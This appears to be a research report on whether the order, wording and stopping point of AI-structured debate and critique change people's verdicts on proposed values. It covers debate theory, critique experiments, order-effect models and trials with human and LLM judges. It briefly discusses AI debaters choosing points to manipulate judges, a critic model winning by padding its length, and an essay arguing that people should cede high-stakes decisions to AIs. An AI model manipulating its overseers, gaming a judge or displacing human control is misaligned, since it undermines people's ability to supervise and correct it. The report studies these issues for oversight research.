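# Path dependence of human value judgments under AI-structured argument

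## How AI debate and critique are meant to help people judge proposed values

A person who hears AI systems argue about a proposed value may accept or reject it depending on the order of the arguments, their wording, or when the arguing stopped. This is called path dependence, because the person's answer depends on the route taken even when the starting point and the arguments are the same. It matters because AI safety researchers hope to use structured argument between AI systems to help people supervise systems that know more than they do, and some of that supervision would involve values. In this report, the judge is the person who hears the arguments and decides, the proposer is the AI system that puts a value forward, and the verdict is the judge's answer to one question at one time.

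### Why a person might have to ratify a value

AI companies already write principles for their models to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, includes the hope that where Claude "sees further and more truly than we do", it can help people see better too. If an AI system ever does see further, it will hold an ethical view that its makers do not yet hold, and somebody will have to decide whether to adopt it.

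AI systems also draft principles from what people tell them. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) started with people's written reasons for preferring one chatbot answer to another, and with survey answers about how AI should behave. A language model rewrote these as general principles. Software grouped the similar ones, the model summarized each group, and a scoring rule picked ten. Because the people who supplied the reasons and answers had never seen the resulting principles, Bell and colleagues call the result a candidate and tell developers to take it back to those people before training anything on it. This step is ratification, in which people are asked for their endorsement, meaning their considered acceptance of a proposed value.

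Writers disagree about whether people should ratify the values AI proposes. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, argues in a guest essay for the research group Forethought that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift through moral reflection, and that keeping human control would be worse. Rivelli (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that AI may help discover ethical proposals but justifying them is still up to people, who are accountable for the result. Ratification would also give people some check on coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

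Asking people whether they agree with a principle is a weak test because they agree with nearly all of them. When Bell and colleagues asked 50 participants to rate their agreement with single principles on a five-point scale, the averages for personal use were 4.57 for principles from an earlier method and 4.44 for principles from their own. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on the political scientist Philip Converse's work in the 1960s to argue that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. A yes to "respect autonomy" therefore tells a developer little about what the same person would want when respecting autonomy means giving up something else they value.

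Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, list four reasons why people's direct answers fall short: they have cognitive and ethical biases, they lack specialist knowledge, they don't have time to work out some questions, and they may misreport the community customs on which the right answer sometimes depends. Irving and Askell propose asking which option a person prefers in light of an argument. Their ideal is the answer the person would give without any of these limits, which they call reflective equilibrium. (Philosophers mostly use the term for a state in which someone has adjusted their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together.) Irving and Askell admit that it is unclear whether the concept is well defined for actual humans.

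### How debate works

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still counts it among the primary approaches to supervising systems whose work people cannot check directly. The original game has five steps:

1. Both AI systems see a question.
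2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each system to raise its chance of winning.

In the original example of AI debate, two systems answer a question about where to go on holiday, one choosing Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing more to say that it expects would change the judge's mind.

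The judge in this example hears nothing about beaches or about Alaska in summer. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible points and replies as a huge tree, and a debate follows one branch. That branch can represent the whole tree because a good enough debater would have steered toward any branch it could win. Losing on this branch is therefore evidence that the debater would have lost on the others. This reasoning depends on a claim that they present as empirical, that in the game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

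"AI safety via debate" supports the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. The analogy replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm *H* that answers yes or no. If one debater makes a statement *x* and the other replies with *y*, the first wins on question *q* when there is some *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is yes. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every", and the class of questions the game can settle grows. With no statements, *H* settles only the problems it can solve quickly (the class P). When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play settles everything in PSPACE, a class that includes working out perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length. But the theorem shows only that we can choose a suitable *H* for each such problem. It doesn't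 show that a human judge would be suitable, or guarantee that a person would give the same answer if the same statements came in a different order.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which software played every role. The judge, an image classifier, had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% of the time when an honest player and a lying player took turns revealing them. The honest player won 87.4% of games when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. The gap is small, but they had reason to expect the second player to do better, and they warn that debate in general might favor one position in the sequence.

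### How critique works

In critique, the simpler procedure, an AI system states the flaws in a proposal and the judge reads them before deciding. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to critique short summaries. A model summarizes some aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and is then asked for a flaw in the summary. It might answer that the summary doesn't mention that the story takes place inside a video game. A person reads the passage, summary and critique and decides whether the flaw is real. People with this help found about 50% more flaws than people without it. When someone had written the summary to mislead, those with critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often.

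People can check a summary against the passage it summarizes, though, and they have no equivalent source text for checking a moral principle. Saunders and colleagues also made their model produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, so readers have to decide which critiques identify real flaws. A model with the same instructions will criticize any moral principle.

Research papers are perhaps a closer comparison, since judging them takes more than checking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and one of them credited an AI review with identifying a major issue that none of the human reviewers had raised. But in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers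 had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four scores are too few to prove much, but they fit the worry that a single critique may anchor everyone who reads it.

Debate and critique can also be combined. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Google model both to solve mathematics problems and to attack the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The solver's reward was its share of the judge's votes, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. With a word limit on the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than it did without a critic. In early runs without the limit, the critiques kept getting longer and the critic almost always won, because the judge favored length. The judge was a model, so the finding does not directly apply to people. Still, Kenton and colleagues name subjective value judgments among the tasks that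 most need this kind of help.

### What happens with human judges

Irving and Askell's main point is that whether debate works depends on how people judge. They describe debate as an amplifier. It could help a biased judge reach better answers than they would alone, if they are willing to adjust once someone exposes the bias. But if the judge is happy to hear the bias confirmed, the winning strategy is to confirm it, and debate could leave them worse off. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it, but they say nobody knows which side people fall on. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that judges who believe an AI system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not.

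In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate with 68 people, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half skeptical ones. Each person judged whether claims about the disease were true or false and rated their confidence. They then answered again after three rounds in which two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers and took questions. For comparison, the same people also did sessions with a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for a randomly assigned answer, right or wrong. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

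Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of single-adviser sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. For skeptical judges, debate's advantage in final accuracy was under five percentage points and could have been due to chance.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in a larger follow-up, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which covered five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy with a single judge rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a lone AI expert again brought no gain. Because earlier work had found that judges can favor whoever speaks second, Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same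 time and then swapped the order of the arguments. This suited their purpose, but it balanced out the order effect without measuring its size.

These results favor debate, but they concern facts. In the COVID-19 experiment, the judge switched sides in roughly a quarter of the debates. Rahman and colleagues could sort the switches into corrections and mistakes because scientific articles had settled which claims were true. Without those answers, they could only have counted the switches. Researchers studying values are usually in that position. Some moral questions may have correct answers, but there is no list of them that a skeptical judge would have to accept. Irving and Askell concede that without an independent source of truth, nobody can measure whether a debate reached the right answer.

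When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, they wrote that one could believe in it for telling cats from dogs and remain skeptical about complex moral questions, where people may not be open to persuasion away from a mistaken first sentiment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether truth keeps its advantage when statements are harder to fact-check. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied debate on subjective questions, arguing that a training method should be tested on them before anyone relies on it there. Researchers can measure persuasiveness without an answer key, but that measure does not show whether the persuaded judge has reached a better view.

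### A principle to ratify

Suppose a proposer offers this principle: *an AI adviser tells a patient an unwelcome prognosis unless the patient has asked not to know*. A judge must ratify or reject it.

Four considerations bear on the choice, and all are true. Patients who know roughly how long they have can decide for themselves how to spend the time. The news causes some patients severe distress, and nobody can take it back. The family also has interests, since relatives may have to arrange care or replace an income, though some would rather shield the patient. Advisers who hold back bad news lose trust, because people can then rely less on their good news too.

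A fact about passport offices could settle the holiday debate. In this one, both debaters can accept all four statements and still disagree, because they differ over how much each should count. A reasonable judge could also doubt the principle itself. Anthropic's constitution discusses a similar case, in which a person with a difficult diagnosis may not want to hear how likely a treatment is to succeed, and suggests that Claude may need to find out gently what the person wants to know. The proposed principle would instead have the adviser share the information without asking first, unless the patient has thought to object.

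Suppose that everyone who speaks to the judge is honest. An honest argument contains no falsehood, and nobody has chosen it to produce a particular verdict. The second condition is needed because true sentences can mislead. Anthropic counts selective emphasis as a means of deception, and it defines manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. A proposer that opened with distress because this judge tends to refuse whatever begins with distress would fail the second condition, even if every sentence were accurate.

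It is generous to assume that AI debaters won't manipulate the judge, because debaters trained to win have a strong incentive to choose points for their effect, and a real system might do so. But manipulation is a familiar problem, and path dependence could remain without it, because some consideration has to come first even if the order is random. Four considerations can be presented in 24 orders, and the wording and stopping point can also vary.

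The same judge might reach different verdicts on the prognosis principle by different honest routes. The difference might be limited to that one answer, or it might amount to a value change, a lasting change in what the judge cares about that shows up on other questions and at later times. This matters particularly for debate, because the judge sees only one branch of the argument and the result is treated as evidence about the whole tree. If the judge ratifies the principle after hearing about self-determination first, but would have refused after hearing about distress first, the verdict is poor evidence about the branches nobody followed. Irving and colleagues saw a version of this problem and suggested asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement still swings the judge's opinion at the end, the method is not working.

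## What path dependence is and how it can be measured

Researchers can test whether the route through the arguments changed a verdict on the prognosis principle, even though nobody knows the correct verdict. They can take similar judges through the same arguments by different routes and compare the answers. It is harder to tell path dependence apart from the other reasons people change their minds.

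### Order dependence

Let *s* be a judge's state of judgment: what they believe, what they care about, and what is on their mind at the moment. An argument *a* takes the judge from one state to another, so *a*(*s*) is the state after hearing *a*, and *b*(*a*(*s*)) is the state after hearing *a* and then *b*. There is order dependence when, for some starting state,

*b*(*a*(*s*)) ≠ *a*(*b*(*s*)).

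Some ways of responding to arguments never produce path dependence. Suppose a judge's state is a single number from 0 to 100. The judge starts at 60, hears two true statements, one about self-determination and one about distress, and endorses the principle if they finish above 50. If the statement about self-determination adds 20 and the one about distress subtracts 20, the judge finishes at 60 in either order. Now suppose the statement about self-determination instead moves the judge halfway to 100, and the one about distress moves them halfway to 0. If self-determination comes first, the judge goes from 60 to 80 to 40 and rejects the principle. If distress comes first, they go from 60 to 30 to 65 and endorse it.

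The judge's state can also differ between routes without changing the verdict. A judge who finishes at 55 by one route and 75 by another endorses the principle both times, but a further objection might change only one of those verdicts.

*Order effects in dynamic semantics* (2013) draws a similar contrast for beliefs. The order of messages makes no difference if each one only adds a proposition to what the listener accepts, but it generally does if a message forces the listener to revise something already accepted. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) proves order dependence in a model with two opposing forces. Messages fade from memory, which favors late ones, but some have an effect only after another message has prepared the listener, which favors presenting the preparatory message early. The point about trust in the prognosis debate might depend on preparation in this way, if it sways only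 judges who have already heard how patients use the news to plan.

*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) distinguishes processes in which the order of past events can matter from those in which only the set of events matters. Its example is a jury whose members announce their opinions one at a time. The process is path-dependent if a juror considers the order in which the others spoke, but not if each juror considers only how many others have said guilty or innocent. Similarly, a judge is path-dependent only if the same four considerations can lead them to different end points. A judge who would have endorsed the prognosis principle if nobody had mentioned distress is just responding to an argument.

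Besides order, a route includes the wording, the way somebody divides the question, and the stopping point. Order is the cleanest of these to study because it can change while every word stays the same. *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) distinguishes the order of information within a single case, as in the prognosis debate, from other order effects, such as the effect of judging several cases in a row.

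### The Bayesian benchmark

The usual standard of comparison is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. For example, the reasoner might start at even odds on whether most patients want to hear an unwelcome prognosis, a factual question that bears on the principle. One survey result is three times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no, and another is half as likely. The odds become 1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5, a probability of 60%, and seeing the surveys in the opposite order gives the same result.

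This still holds if the surveys overlap, for instance because they questioned some of the same patients. For a hypothesis *H* and two pieces of evidence *a* and *b*,

final odds = starting odds × P(*a* and *b* | *H*) / P(*a* and *b* | not *H*),

and "*a* and *b*" means the same as "*b* and *a*". The order can matter only if it is itself evidence. A Bayesian who knows that a debater chose the opening point may infer something from the choice, but a random order gives them nothing to infer.

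The guarantee also requires a single set of starting probabilities. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) studies people who are unsure which starting probabilities to use and so keep several sets. When they receive new information, they drop the sets that now look implausible and update the rest. The earliest information can determine which sets they keep, so they typically show primacy, meaning that earlier information influences them more than later information (the reverse is recency). Their conclusions depend on the order even though they follow a definite rule and may hear nothing false.

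People depart from the benchmark even on factual questions. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) cites a laboratory experiment by Agranov and Reshidi in which the order of signals affected people's final beliefs. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes such results as departures from "Bayesian path independence" and cites Hogarth and Einhorn's work on belief adjustment, which found both primacy and recency effects.

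Unlike beliefs updated by Bayes' rule, values may change without new information. A judge who already knows that bad news distresses some patients learns nothing when a debater mentions it, so Bayes' rule gives them no reason to change their verdict, but the reminder may still change it. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, Dietrich and List (2009) note that standard rational choice theory fixes a person's fundamental preferences and attributes all other preference changes to new information. In their alternative, each option has many dimensions, only some of which motivate the person at a given time. When the motivating dimensions change, the person's preferences can change too, even without new facts. For the prognosis principle, the dimensions might be self-determination, distress, the family's interests and trust.

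This removes the Bayesian guarantee, but it doesn't make order effects inevitable. If each argument only added its dimension to the list and the judge weighed the whole list at the end, all 24 orders would give the same verdict. Order matters if an early dimension crowds out a later one, or if the judge weighs the family's interests differently after starting to see the question as one about the patient's rights.

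Some philosophers would reject the contrast, because if there is a fact about whether the principle is right, a judge can assign a probability to its being right, and the benchmark applies again. But the judge would then have to decide how much more likely it is that some patients would be distressed if the principle were wrong than if it were right, and it is hard to see how to estimate that.

### Noise, learning, manipulation and passing shifts

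People often give different answers to the same moral question for no apparent reason. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, and to judge them again in the same order 6–8 days later. On average, 14% of people moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. Few of these changes looked like considered changes of mind. In a third round, people who had changed a judgment were more likely than others to change it again, and those who reported changing their minds through thought or discussion accounted for less than a fifth of the changes.

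Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating some of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their larger study, with 82 participants, about 12–14% of answers to the controversial choices differed from the person's usual answer. For choices on which nearly everyone agreed, the figure was at most 1%. Noise is therefore greatest on contested questions, where ratification would matter most, and this makes path dependence harder to measure. The researchers also shuffled the positions of the patients and their features, so the figures may include some effect of layout.

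Suppose a judge endorses the prognosis principle after hearing about self-determination first, and rejects it a week later after hearing about distress first. The reversal could be path dependence, but perhaps one judge in seven would have reversed even if the order had stayed the same. A researcher therefore has to know how often judges reverse when they hear the arguments in the same order both times.

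Learning produces a change that doesn't depend on the order of the arguments. A judge might oppose the principle until they hear that advisers who hold back bad news lose trust. If that point wins them over wherever it comes in the debate, they have learned something or seen its importance. Learning and path dependence can occur in the same debate. For example, the arguments might raise support for the principle in every order, but raise it more in some orders than in others.

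Manipulation concerns why the judge heard the arguments in a particular order, as when a proposer opens with distress to get a refusal. It can also work without path dependence, since a lie about how patients react could mislead the judge wherever it appears. Path dependence also lets a manipulator influence the judge by choosing the order. Randomizing the order prevents this, though the order still affects the judgment.

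A passing shift in verdict also differs from a value change. Page distinguishes processes in which history affects the next outcome from those in which it affects the long-run pattern. He illustrates the first with an urn that starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Somebody draws a ball, returns it, and adds a ball of the opposite color. Early draws change the odds of the next draw, but the urn always approaches half maroon and half brown. Similarly, after the prognosis debate, a judge might reject the principle today because distress came first, then return to their usual view within a month.

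If the judge's values have changed, the change will also show in their judgments of other cases. Someone who now gives distress more weight might also want an AI adviser to soften its criticism of a first novel, or to keep quiet about a stranger's failing business. Page discusses a theorem that if a process has a finite number of states, has fixed rules for moving between them, and can get from any state to any other, then its long-run pattern does not depend on its history. An effect on a judge can therefore last only if at least one of these conditions fails. For example, the judge might make a public commitment and never go back on it, or the first argument might permanently change how they respond to later ones. Page adds that when there are very many states, the long run may be too far away to matter.

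### The basic experiment

An experiment can separate most of these possibilities if it includes the right groups:

1. The researcher writes the four considerations once and fixes their wording and length.
2. Chance assigns each judge to one of two orders, self-determination first or distress first. A third group hears no arguments.
3. Every judge gives a verdict on the principle.
4. About a week later, the judges who heard arguments return. Half hear the same order again, as the retest group, and half hear the other order.
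5. At a later follow-up, the judges answer the original question and some new questions that turn on the same values, without hearing the arguments again.

Random assignment makes the two order groups alike on average, so if their first verdicts differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is an order effect. The group without arguments helps measure learning. If 30% of its members endorse the principle, compared with 62% and 48% in the order groups, then the arguments raised support by at least 18 points in either order. The retest group provides a measure of noise, and the follow-up shows whether the effect lasts and spreads to other questions. Random assignment also prevents anyone from choosing an order to win over a particular judge.

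The retest is hard to design because judges who remember their first answer may just repeat it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between rounds to make the dilemmas harder to recognize. Waiting longer between rounds helps judges forget their first answer, but it also gives them more time to change their minds for good reasons.

Noise is also measurable. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, gives an example in which 100 people answer the same question twice. Each time 75 choose option A, but 20 people switch, ten in each direction. If everyone has a stable preference and reports the wrong one with probability *e*, a person switches by making exactly one error in two answers, so 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.20 and *e* is about 11%. The share who really prefer A is then 82%, although only 75% choose it each time. This calculation assumes that errors are equally likely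 in both directions. If they aren't, the same data fit a range of estimates.

### What a 14-point gap shows

Suppose 200 judges hear each order. With self-determination first, 124 of them (62%) endorse the prognosis principle. With distress first, 96 (48%) do. The gap is 14 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) ≈ 0.049.

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 4 to 24 points. The order probably matters, but 400 judges are too few to tell whether the effect is small or large.

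Errors like those Birnbaum describes would make the gap look smaller than it is, because they pull both percentages toward 50%. If judges report the wrong verdict with probability *e* in both orders, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. At an error rate of 11%, an observed gap of 14 points implies a true gap of about 18 points.

A 14-point gap between the two orders means that at least 14% of judges would have answered differently in the other order. The share is exactly 14% only if nobody shifts against the trend. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, discusses an experiment in which the order of the stories changed by 22 points the share of people who thought it worse to deceive a friend than a stranger. She infers a 22% chance that the order determined a person's judgment, but if some people shifted against the trend, the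 chance was higher.

Each judge in the prognosis experiment has two possible verdicts, one for each order, and the researcher sees only one of them. The same percentages are compatible with very different groups of judges:

| How a judge would respond | Fewest path-dependent judges | Most path-dependent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses in both orders | 48% | 10% |
| Endorses only with self-determination first | 14% | 52% |
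| Endorses only with distress first | 0% | 38% |
| Rejects in both orders | 38% | 0% |
| **Would answer differently in the other order** | **14%** | **90%** |

In both columns, 62% of judges endorse the principle when self-determination comes first and 48% when distress comes first. At most 38% could go against this trend, rejecting the principle with self-determination first but endorsing it with distress first, because only 38% reject it with self-determination first. So between 14% and 90% of judges would answer differently in the other order, and sampling error widens that range. Some of these judges would change their answer through noise alone.

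*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives bounds of this kind for experiments that compare two versions of a product or policy. If half the users click a button under each version, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have reversed what every user does. An average could hide an order effect in the same way. Suppose 30% of judges side with whichever consideration they hear first, another 30% side with whichever they hear last, and order makes no difference to the rest. The average gap would be zero, although 60% of the judges would reverse their verdicts if the order were switched.

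Adding more judges reduces sampling error but doesn't narrow the range of 14% to 90%. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains that randomization gives no information about how a person's two possible answers are related. It also notes that the extremes occur only in unusual circumstances, so 90% should be read as an upper limit rather than a likely value.

Knowing more about the judges can lower the upper limit on how many would answer differently if the order changed. Suppose half of them had said beforehand that they would want to know their own prognosis. Of these judges, 94% endorse the principle with self-determination first and 76% with distress first. Of the other half, 30% and 20% do. The overall percentages are still 62% and 48%, but at most 6% of the first half and 20% of the second could endorse the principle only with distress first. That averages 13%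 of all judges, which lowers the upper limit from 90% to 40%.

Another approach is to test the same judges in both orders. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing separate groups cannot by itself show accurately how much framing affects moral judgment. In the prognosis experiment, suppose 20% of judges switch when they hear the same order twice and 35% switch when they hear the other order. The 15-point difference understates the share of judges with real reversals, because a random error sometimes cancels a real reversal. Under Birnbaum's simple error rule, the observed rate is 20% plus 0.6 times that share, so the share is 25%. This estimate assumes that the first session doesn't affect the second, but by the second session judges have already heard all four considerations, and some will want to be consistent with their earlier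 answers.

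## How the order of arguments changes verdicts

The order of arguments often changes verdicts, but the first argument has the advantage in some experiments and the last in others. In 1992, the decision researchers Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the best-known attempt to predict which one will have it, the belief-adjustment model. In this model, a person starts with an opinion and adjusts it after each new piece of information.

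### The belief-adjustment model

Let *S* be the judge's support for a principle, from 0 for certain rejection to 1 for certain endorsement. An argument in favor with strength *a* moves the judge that share of the way from *S* to 1. An argument against with strength *b* moves them that share of the way from *S* to 0:

in favor: new *S* = *S* + *a*(1 − *S*)

against: new *S* = *S* − *bS*

The full formula also has a constant for each direction, because some people respond more to criticism than to support. Both constants are 1 here.

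Suppose the judge of the prognosis principle starts at 0.5 and hears one argument on each side, both with strength 0.6. If the argument in favor comes first, support rises to 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 and then falls to 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the argument against comes first, support falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. As in the earlier example, where each argument moved the judge halfway, the two orders lead to opposite verdicts, each favoring the side heard last (recency).

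The last argument wins because the opposing argument before it leaves more room to change the judge's view. The argument against lowers the principle's score by 0.48 when the judge has just heard the case in favor, but by only 0.30 when they haven't. Ibrahim and Shehata, in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect, in which bad news lowers a strong belief more than a weak one and good news raises it less.

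A little algebra shows how large the effect should be. Wherever the judge starts,

(support when the argument in favor comes last) − (support when it comes first) = *a* × *b*.

The gap is 0.36 with two arguments of strength 0.6, but only 0.04 with two of strength 0.2. So order should matter most when both sides argue well, which is what debate training is meant to produce. Consistent with this, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that recency effects were larger when the conflicting pieces of evidence were further apart in value. The effects persisted after participants had training to help them understand the task.

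In this model, the verdict still depends on the order of speeches when debates are longer. If the two sides alternate, speaking twice each, and every speech has strength 0.6, the judge ends at 0.29 when the opponent of the principle speaks last and at 0.71 when its supporter does. Real debaters run out of new points, though, so their later speeches would probably be weaker.

When all the arguments point the same way, the model predicts no order effect, as *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) notes. Two arguments in favor, with strengths 0.6 and 0.3, move the judge's belief from 0.5 to 0.86 in either order. Likewise, a judge who reads only a list of a proposal's flaws should end with the same belief whatever the order of the list.

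The prediction can reverse if the judge forms no opinion until the end. Hogarth and Einhorn expected that in short, simple tasks people would anchor on the first item and then make a single adjustment for everything else. If that adjustment is too small, the result is primacy. Suppose the second argument has a weight of only 0.3 instead of 0.6. The judge then finishes at 0.56 if the argument in favor came first and at 0.44 if it came second. The first argument has the advantage only when the second argument's weight is below 0.375.

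In complex tasks, however, Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency even when people give only a final verdict. Holding a lot of material in mind is hard, so people go back to updating their opinions as they read. Hogarth and Einhorn counted legal judgments as complex, and a debate about the prognosis principle probably is too.

### Judging at each step or only at the end

Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested whether the timing of judgments matters. They gave 159 people a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother wrongly convicted of killing her two sons. Participants saw four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defense evidence, with the two sets in random order. Some estimated the probability of guilt after every piece, and the others only after each set of four.

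Among participants who judged every piece of evidence, the average final estimate was 67% when the prosecution evidence came last and 48% when the defense evidence came last. Their verdicts also depended on the order. Qiao and Lagnado found no order effect among participants who judged whole sets, contrary to Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for complex tasks. This may be because these participants fitted all the evidence into a single story about what had happened, so its order mattered less.

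In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set all at once. The average estimates were 61% when the prosecution went last and 55% when the defense did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the 95% interval runs from about 4 points in favor of the side that went first to about 15 points in favor of the side that went last, so a moderate recency effect is still possible.

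Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if not. From these answers they calculated what each person should have concluded by Bayes' rule. The people who judged every piece mostly came close to the calculated answer, but their final estimates depended on the order of the evidence. Bayes' rule can't produce an order effect if the strength of the evidence stays fixed, so the same evidence probably seemed stronger or weaker depending on what came before it. A judge's verdict might therefore be path-dependent even if the judge reasons consistently at every step.

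### How an interim verdict affects the final one

In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) tested 120 people in Poland: 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people with no legal background. Each participant read summaries of six real criminal cases, with one part of each summary suggesting guilt and the other suggesting innocence. Participants rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10 after reading both parts, and for half of the cases they also gave an interim rating after the first part.

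All four groups showed a recency effect, giving more weight to the evidence that came last. Wojciechowski and colleagues found no evidence that the legal professionals were less affected, though 18 prosecutors are too few to support a firm conclusion on their own. Giving an interim rating also made the final rating more extreme, in the direction of the last evidence.

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave English translations of the same cases to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2. The table shows the average final ratings, where higher numbers mean more guilt.

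| Who judged | Interim rating | Evidence of innocence last | Evidence of guilt last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

For people, the interim question roughly doubled the gap between the two orders, although it gave them no new information. A simple explanation, from the belief-adjustment model, is that having to state an opinion halfway through makes people update step by step when they would otherwise have waited. Wojciechowski and colleagues prefer an explanation from quantum probability, which uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics but not its physics. On this account, answering a question replaces an uncertain state of mind with a definite one, and later evidence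 then acts on that new state.

The participants read the cases at home, where nobody could check that they followed the order, and the experiment was not preregistered. A laboratory follow-up found both effects again. But Qiao and Lagnado's participants who judged whole sets had also given an opinion halfway through, and they showed no order effect. Wojciechowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Yearsley and Pothos in which interim judgments had the opposite effect. The more often people had to judge a suspect's guilt, the less likely they were to abandon their initial belief. So an interim verdict can change the final one, but nobody can yet reliably say in which direction.

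This complicates the check that Irving and colleagues proposed, in which the judge gives an opinion after different statements to show whether it has settled. If the judge of the prognosis principle has to give an opinion after hearing about self-determination, doing so may change how they respond to the point about distress. The check would then have helped to cause part of the swing it measured.

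Language models didn't respond like people in such tests, which makes them questionable substitutes even though they are cheap and don't remember their previous answers. Asking for an interim rating raised GPT-4o's final rating of guilt in both orders, but moved people's final ratings toward the latest evidence. Bessis and colleagues found weaker order effects in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths also varied whether the question came during the evidence or only at the end. They found that many models diverged from people, and that the effects of position were worse in newer models than in their predecessors. This conflicts with Bessis and colleagues' result, so order effects don't seem to shrink steadily as models advance. Because models and people can differ, a debate format that shows no order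 effects with a model as judge might still show them with a person.

### Philosophers and moral dilemmas

In some of the best-known experiments on how order affects moral judgments, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers resist order effects better than other people. They used versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, someone can stop it by pushing a person into its path.

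Most people think it is wrong to push someone in front of a trolley to save five others, but many accept flipping a switch that diverts the trolley and kills one person instead of five. People who judge the push first are more likely to condemn the switch as well, while people who judge the switch first usually approve of it and still condemn pushing. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) reported order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups.

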